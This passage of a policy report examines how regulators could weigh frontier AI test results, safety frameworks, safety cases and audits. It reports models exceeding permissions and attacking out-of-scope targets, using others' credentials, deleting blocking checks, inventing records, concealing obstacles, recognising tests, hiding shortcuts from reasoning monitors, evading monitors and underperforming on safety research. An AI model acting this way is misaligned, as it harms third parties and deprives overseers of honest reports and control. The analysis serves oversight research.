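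OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters used in the product. The results should therefore understate how hard the product is to attack, but a regulator would need a test of the whole product to know by how much.

Government testers have found weaknesses of that kind. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. CAISI found two security flaws that its experts first thought were useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model, they could take over a user's session about half the time. Testing the software and the model separately could have missed this danger.

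Comparing safeguard scores between companies is risky. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that differences in reported attack success often come from how testers measured it. It also cites a finding that some models give dishonest answers to harmful requests, and that these answers fooled every automatic judge the researchers tried. If a judge counts a fluent but useless answer as dangerous help, the safeguards look weaker than they are.

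A safeguard score also needs to be reported with how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would stop every attack. OpenAI reports both measures for GPT-6 Astra and found that both improved. Many of OpenAI's other safety tests use conversations that earlier models handled badly, so error rates in those tests are much higher than in ordinary use.

Safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, so before release it made both models refuse more high-risk requests. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly offset the decline. The older model's result would have been poor evidence about the newer one, even though they were only about two months apart.

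### Testing behaviour

Behaviour tests check whether a model causes harm that no user asked for. In a scenario test, researchers put a model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task, such as an assignment it cannot complete within its permissions, and observe what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the failures the company looks for, including getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, destroying data and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents.

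Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the scenario. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In AISI's own simulations of cybersecurity work, Astra completed an attack on a third party outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

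So Astra behaved better than the other model in one test and worse in the other. Skill may partly explain this, since AISI counted completed attacks and Astra is the more capable hacker. The wording of the task also mattered, since the behaviour fell substantially when AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. But AISI also found that Astra, while reasoning, had often recognized the limits and then gone beyond them anyway, which unclear instructions can't easily explain.

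OpenAI revised its system card six days after publishing it, to explain how its test relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face break-in. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This warning matters for any test that a developer builds after an incident, because the developer will try to fix the fault behind the incident, and a good score may show only that this fault is gone.

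A fixed set of scenarios also cannot cover everything. OpenAI therefore uses other AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change a task to look for misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such a search can reveal faults nobody had thought to test for, but it can't measure how often they occur.

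OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed behaviour tests, which showed that it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to exceed its permissions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks.

### Evaluation awareness

The main threat to behaviour tests is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real cases but in only 0.5% of the cases it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten and treats the rest as real cases, testers will measure a rate of about 1.5%, and running more trials will not correct the error.

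Researchers had clear evidence of the effect by 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly showed that it suspected a test about 13% of the time in one set of automated audits, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognizing the tests therefore accounted for some of its improvement, but not all of it.

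The problem has since grown. References to being tested appeared much more often with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had early access to Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, as Transformer reported.

The November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports still more signs of evaluation awareness. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most behaviour tests, but its scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than the older model's because it may have recognized more of the tests. Mowshowitz thinks people should assume that later Astra models will always recognize tests. The card doesn't prove this, but a regulator would be prudent to assume it when deciding how much weight to give a clean result.

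A model's awareness that it is being tested casts less doubt on bad results than on good ones. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles it knew had affected its work. If a model leaves these out even when it may suspect a test, there is little reason to expect it to be more honest elsewhere. Bad results are less informative when the test looks like a game, because a model that mistakes a simulated break-in for a hacking contest may do things it would not do to a real company.

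OpenAI has evidence that tests can make models look worse than they are. It compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in similar real work. Models that often reasoned about how someone would grade them respected warnings more often in real work than in the tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. This is one developer's study of its own models, but if other researchers can repeat the result, behaviour tests may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often each one misbehaves.

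More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, at least for a while. Several 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did little better than chance when asked to tell one set of simulated coding tasks from real ones. OpenAI now also tests new models by having them continue from a point in a record of real work, while another model imitates the responses of the software involved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But an inconsistent response from the imitated software can reveal the test, and newer models are better at noticing these inconsistencies. Testers will have to show that a scenario still works for each more capable model.

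### Reading a model's reasoning as evidence

Most frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Testers read it for signs that a model has recognized a test, is planning to cheat or is hiding something. This is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what the model will do.

Training can easily break that link. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the model had learned, in part, to stop writing about them.

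A regulator who counted only admitted shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement after the mistake. But a perfect reader of the model's reasoning would have missed 364 shortcuts in every 1,000, up from 112 before it. Nobody at Google intended this, so a developer's good faith does not guarantee that its model's reasoning is still informative.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. According to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model released in October, Google also avoids training directly against its monitors, the programs that watch for misbehaviour. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Argon can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This loss of performance offers some protection, since the most dangerous projects are likely to be hard.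 The protection would weaken if models learned to do more without writing out their reasoning.

OpenAI's models show signs of moving that way. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to change how it wrote its reasoning, it complied in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes commit sabotage without being detected. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests. In most of these cases, researchers had asked for the evasion, and OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. But GPT-6 Astra also did worse at safety research without being asked to, and in most of those sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so.

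Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting misbehaviour than for ruling it out. If a model writes out a plan to deceive its user, testers have a strong reason to investigate, but clean reasoning may mean either that the model behaved well or that it hid its misbehaviour. A regulator should ask whether any training penalized the reasoning, including by accident. It should also ask for a measurement of how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability. Testers can estimate this by collecting cases in which the model's actions show that it misbehaved, and counting how many a monitor catches from the reasoning alone.

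### What a regulator could conclude

A bad result usually supports a firmer conclusion than a good one, because one example can prove that something is possible.

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model can do at least this much | These testers did not get the model to do it with the tools and time they had |
| Trial with people | People did better with the model than without it | Any effect was probably smaller than the trial could detect |
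| Safeguard test | There is at least one way past the safeguards | The safeguards withstood these attackers for this long |
| Behaviour test | The model breaks the rule in some circumstances | The model kept the rule in these scenarios, perhaps because it recognized them |

A bad result can justify delaying a release, adding safeguards or restricting access, unless the developer can show that the test was faulty. Good results do not entitle a regulator to call a model safe, but they can support a limited statement, such as that a named version resisted 40 hours of attack by a named team. The statement is stronger if the team was skilled, had a strong incentive to succeed and had already done so against other models.

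Outsiders also have to be able to check a test result. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. A claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests means little without the requests, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, yet developers often withhold some of these. Claude Mythos Preview came with a long technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations by AISI and another British institute, but key parts of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

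A regulator could adapt a rule proposed for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Researchers would list all their safety claims and what someone would need to check each one. They would publish the test materials if doing so is harmless. If publication could help an attacker, approved reviewers would examine the materials in confidence. If even confidential review is too dangerous, the researchers could still describe the result but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mainly Chinese and European experts, likewise calls for safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

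Reproducible tests would make it possible to catch ordinary errors as well as exaggeration. In the month after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected scores from a misconfigured health test and replaced some of its behaviour tests with updated versions. It also warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its tests and scoring rules keep changing. These practices are reasonable for a developer, but they leave a regulator unable to tell from the published figures whether models are getting safer.

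The proposal's default of openness understates a drawback of full publication, which is that public test questions can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI had to replace ExploitBench for this reason. Confidential review would often suit a regulator better, even when the materials are harmless. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact model version it tested, and a second team could then rerun a sample of the tests and add some that the developer had never seen.

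## Developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

Someone has to weigh a model's test results against its safeguards and decide whether to go ahead. A regulator that wants to check that decision needs the reasoning in writing. It could ask for the developer's safety framework, which California and the EU already require from some companies. It could also ask for a risk report, which describes how dangerous the developer's current models are and why the developer accepts that risk, or for a safety case like the one Google DeepMind wrote about scheming.

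A safety framework governs what a company does, while a standard of safe and reliable operation would apply to how its model behaves in use, so a company could satisfy either one and fail the other.

### How a safety framework works

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, and most use the same basic procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, addresses the risk of cyberattacks in four steps.

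1. OpenAI chooses which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It sets capability thresholds. A model counts as "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It counts as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack by itself.
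3. It attaches safeguards to each threshold. A High model needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before release. A Critical model needs further safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them.
4. It makes a decision. Staff report on the model's capabilities and on the safeguards. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process.

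Thresholds with similar names can differ a lot between companies. For example, all the largest developers watch for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if AI research by AI is a plausible cause. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress about five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose progress had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's. A regulator therefore learns little from a report that a model is "below threshold" unless it knows which company's threshold was used.

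### What three developers accept

None of the three leading American developers gives a number for acceptable risk. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers safeguards adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", which is circular. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This requirement resembles the benefit test in the FRONTIER Act and has the same weakness.

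| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Risk that the benefits justify | Risk at an "acceptable level", with safeguards in proportion | Risk of severe harm that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Top leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
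| How rivals' models count | They can help justify going ahead, but the board and a group of trustees must then approve | They can make weaker safeguards acceptable | They can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions |
| What the company can change | The whole policy, if the board approves | The whole framework, which it reviews at least yearly | The whole framework |

All three companies leave room to argue that a model adds little danger because rivals have released something similar. OpenAI would lower its safeguards only if it had confirmed that a rival's model was equally capable and less protected, judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, acknowledged the change publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of malicious requests and the rival's stopped 90%, lowering OpenAI's to 91% would still leave them stronger than the rival's,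 but would let through nine times as many malicious requests. This may do little harm if every attacker can already use the rival's model. It would do more harm if the rival later fixed its safeguards or withdrew the model.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out alone and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, favors honesty about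 constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July.

The change shows the risk for regulators of relying on voluntary promises. A company can withdraw a promise when it becomes burdensome to keep, which is when the public most needs it. Anthropic must still publish each new version and record what changed, so outsiders can at least see when it withdraws a promise.

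Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary promises from their legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers its duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for laws such as California's. This could just be a way to organize documents, but it may also mean that a company's strictest promises are in a document that the state can't enforce. A regulator would have to establish which document legally binds the company before comparing the company's conduct with it.

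### The government's voluntary guidance

NIST has drafted guidance that covers many of the same topics. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sets seven objectives for managing misuse: identify the risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do this. Developers may meet these objectives in any way they consider appropriate and proportionate.

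The guidance is broader than the company frameworks. It covers harms well below catastrophe, such as sexual images of children or fake nudes of real people, and it gives tasks to other businesses in the supply chain, including cloud providers, app stores and the websites that host open models. Like the company frameworks, it assesses risk in relative terms, considering only the extra risk that a model adds to what people could already do.

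The second draft came out in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version. A regulator could still use the seven objectives as a checklist, but would have to decide what counts as meeting them.

### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

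The researchers found the largest gap in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that adopted its best peers' practices would score 75%. The median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Banks have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and an AI company could appoint both without waiting for scientific advances.

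Analysing and evaluating risk looks harder, because even the best practices combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero for looking for dangers beyond the usual ones, such as weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control over a model, companies tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

Many promises also leave the company free to do nothing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the usual parts of a framework. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify such major steps with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a company promises only to consider a pause, it is hard to prove that it broke that promise.

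These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague framework would score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and other experts might weight them differently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that the study scored, but the finding on risk tolerance still holds because neither new version contains a numerical limit.

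### Whether frameworks cover everyday reliability

The frameworks barely cover reliability in ordinary work. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to other documents. *Frontier Safety*, on Google DeepMind's website, describes the company's framework as a way to ensure that models "remain reliable", but the framework covers only "significant" and "severe" risks and sets no error rate for any task. The imagined chemical plant accident that killed 60 people would fall far below OpenAI's threshold, and so would $10 billion of small losses spread across many companies.

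The frameworks cover reliability only where a failure could lead to a disaster. OpenAI lists "instruction alignment" as one possible reason to believe that a model won't cause severe harm. The term means that the model consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones. Anthropic considers whether models with wide access inside AI companies might sabotage research on their successors. A developer that collected evidence for either purpose would also learn something about everyday reliability, but neither company promises that a customer's agent will do ordinary tasks correctly, such as making a booking.

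This division is reasonable for a document about catastrophes, because listing every possible fault would distract from the worst ones. But a regulator who required only a safety framework would be enforcing half of a standard that covers both safety and reliability.

### Following a framework and being safe

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

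OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed 11 days later. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release.

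Taken literally, the promise to halt development required OpenAI to stop completely until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, which the 2025 framework did not do. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI could reply that it did not confirm the capability until September, and that its stricter controls were the safeguards the promise called for. Both readings are defensible, and only OpenAI's employees and board members had to choose between them.

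Astra is equally dangerous whichever reading is right. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. Filters and monitoring add more protection. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so an inspector could confirm that OpenAI had followed every step without learning how likely Astra is to help an attacker.

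OpenAI's earlier break-in at Hugging Face also happened without OpenAI breaking a promise. It killed nobody and caused far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it was not the kind of harm the framework exists to prevent. OpenAI later said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

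A company can also break its framework without endangering anyone, such as by publishing a report a week late. Compliance checks are still useful, because a company that ignores its own deadlines may be ignoring more important things. Anthropic commissions an outside check about once a year and says it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### Risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report describes how each kind of catastrophe might happen, what tests show about each model, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk and disclose noteworthy cases in which it departed from the safeguards described in the previous report.

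Anthropic's risk report is closer to what a safety regulator needs than a framework is, because it covers the danger that exists now. It includes all the company's public models, and internal ones that may pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. This matters because a company that published only the comparison with rivals could make almost any model appear harmless.

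AI can advance considerably in the three to six months between reports, so Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, though the company decides what counts as significant. Outside review of a full report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trustees can also request a review at any time. GovAI considers the reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR, which reviewed part of one report, agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with the report about how strong the evidence was.

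### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe enough and sets out everything that would have to be true for the claim to hold, whereas a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

A safety case has four parts. The top claim names the system, the use and the limit on harm. Sub-claims divide it into statements small enough to check. Each sub-claim has evidence and an explanation of why that evidence supports it. The last part lists the doubts that would defeat each sub-claim and answers them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and managers of tall buildings have since used them.

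Safety cases for AI usually argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. The first argument is the simplest, but it fails as models improve. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and by then it usually can't argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question.

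OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes.

Apollo Research is assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four sub-claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third sub-claim is weak evidence without the fourth, because a model that hid its reasoning could also have no recorded attempts.

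### An example: an agent alone with a company's code

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to work on its software overnight with nobody watching. The agent handles 20 tasks a night, or 7,300 a year, and a person reviews its changes before they reach customers. The top claim of the safety case is that this version of the agent, with these permissions, will cause a permanent loss of code or data less than once in ten years, and will not leak code or put a hidden flaw in the product.

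| Sub-claim | Evidence | What it rests on | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent damages code or data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 trials without damage | Tests, if the tasks are typical | The model recognizes tests, or its developer updates it |
| Backups fail to restore the damage less than 1 time in 100 | 300 restore drills without a failure | Tests | The agent has a password that lets it delete backups |
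| The agent cannot send code outside the company | Inspection of its permissions, and attempts to break out | Tests and inspection | The software that confines it has an unknown flaw |
| Reviewers catch hidden flaws | Flaws that testers plant | Tests, plus a judgement that real flaws would look similar | Reviewers facing 20 changes every morning stop reading closely |
| The agent is not trying to do harm | Behaviour tests and its written reasoning | Mostly judgement | The model hides its intentions |
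| These are all the harms that matter | Past incidents and engineers' experience | Judgement | Something happens that nobody listed |
| One permanent loss in ten years is acceptable | A decision by the company's managers | Judgement | Customers would suffer the loss and never agreed to it |

Breaking up the claim makes it much cheaper to test. One loss in ten years is one in 73,000 tasks, so testing the agent alone would take about 219,000 clean trials and cost $1.1 million at $5 each. With backups, the company needs only 3,000 trials of the agent, for $15,000, and 300 restore drills. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a permanent loss occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, or about once in 14 years. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a component that is too unreliable, so the company can be at least 90% confident in the combined result.

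The calculation assumes independence, which no number of trials will establish. If the agent can delete the backups, one bad decision can destroy them and the code. The company therefore has to show from the system's design that the agent has no access to the backups. A well-made safety case states the independence assumption where an inspector will find it.

The safety case also stops being valid when its conditions change. If an engineer gives the agent an administrator's password to fix an urgent fault, the sub-claims about backups and leaks both lapse, even if the agent behaves perfectly. The company then has to restore the old permissions or write a new argument.

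A regulator could ask for a case like this one today, since most of the sub-claims about damage can be tested and the harm has a limit. A table for the claim that a model won't help anyone start a pandemic would look much the same, but far more entries in the third column would read "judgement".

### Arguments that confirm what people already believe

In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have revealed the fire hazard but did not. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the task as a paperwork exercise.

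Leveson, the MIT safety engineer, has made a similar criticism of safety cases. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. An AI developer has an even stronger motive to conclude that its model is safe, because a rival may release a similar model within weeks. Anthropic also warns that advanced models may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might manipulate the evidence about themselves, a problem Nimrod's engineers did not have.

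Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, defend safety cases but think AI researchers use the name without following the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and rest the claim that it is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. The researchers point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In one published example, they found that the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new cyberattacks was linked directly to test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence was enough.

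AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the method's record in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record doesn't support safety cases for AI if developers leave out the practices behind it. That seems right, though those practices are easier to prescribe than to follow. An aircraft designer can add a second hydraulic system and calculate the effect, while a developer who changes the training data often can't predict how the model's behavior will change. OpenAI's plan to require safety documents before training continues would at least mean that the safety argument is made while the developer can still change the model.

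Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he worries that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people think, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. If a company can release a model only after arguing that it is safe, its staff will be under pressure to produce that argument whatever they believe. In a risk report, they could write that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and that they don't know how to lower it.

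Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to bad safety cases. Risk reports can be biased too, since the same employees write them under the same commercial pressure. An honest risk estimate of 1% doesn't determine whether the company may go ahead, and unless a regulator has set a limit, the company also decides that.

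Others have suggested that a regulator should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason to be cautious about the format, but the idea is sound if the people who write the risk case have nothing to gain from a release. In the coding agent example, they might ask who can delete the backups, and they could ask this before anyone pays for 3,000 trials.

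## Independent audits and government access

A regulator could use outsiders for three jobs. For example, a developer's policy might require testers to attack a model's safeguards for 40 hours before release. A compliance auditor checks the records to see whether the testers put in 40 hours. An adequacy assessor judges whether 40 hours is enough for that model. An independent tester runs their own attacks on the safeguards.

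These jobs call for different access. A compliance auditor needs timesheets, decision records and staff to interview, but can do most of the work without access to the model. A tester needs the model and few documents. An adequacy assessor needs both kinds of access and must also know how much risk is acceptable, which most laws don't specify. A statute that requires "an independent audit" without specifying which kind will probably produce compliance audits, because they are cheap and rarely lead to disputes with the client.

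### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intent) from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the report's misalignment section for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

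The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

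A reviewer could agree with only part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. Some concern what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern what the models are inclined to do, or whether safeguards would limit the harm. The claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice has four supporting claims, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these can justify the stronger conclusion if they are independent. But if models recognize tests, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its latest behaviour tests could both be wrong for the same reason.

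An auditor can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the evidence offered for it. Suppose a reviewer who knows only how capable some models are thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. The developer's methods would lead it to report a low risk 95% of the time if the risk were low, but also 60% of the time if the risk were high. Reading the developer's report should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 86%, so most of that confidence comes from what the reviewer already knew about the models' capabilities.

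A regulator should ask auditors how large they think the risk is and, separately, whether the developer's methods would have revealed a larger risk. A single pass-or-fail result would have left out METR's more useful finding.

Confidence based on a model's limits also becomes outdated quickly. METR's conclusion applied to the models that existed in July, and Anthropic's best score on the Remote Labor Index had more than doubled by November.

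METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), used much more information than the last, drawing on extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because this estimate is so close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a threshold, METR could not tell whether the company had crossed it, even with good access.

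### How much an auditor needs to see

Many outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers, which is known as black-box access. This is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but testers need more access to check other claims. To check for sandbagging, they may need to examine the model's internal activity, or train it further and see whether its scores jump. An auditor needs the training records to find out whether training penalized the model's written reasoning.

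Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit can be right about the system it covered and still mislead people about the company. Auditors may study a well-guarded public model while employees use a riskier one internally, or they may test settings that the developer changes the following week. They may find the public interface secure while the weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

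A company's own account won't reveal faults that the company hasn't noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses an eleven-month gap in a filter's coverage that the company had previously missed and that worsened its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. An outsider who regularly sent forbidden test requests might have found the gap much sooner.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence to place in an audit. At any level, the audit's findings can be favorable or unfavorable to the company.

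| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they can catch | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
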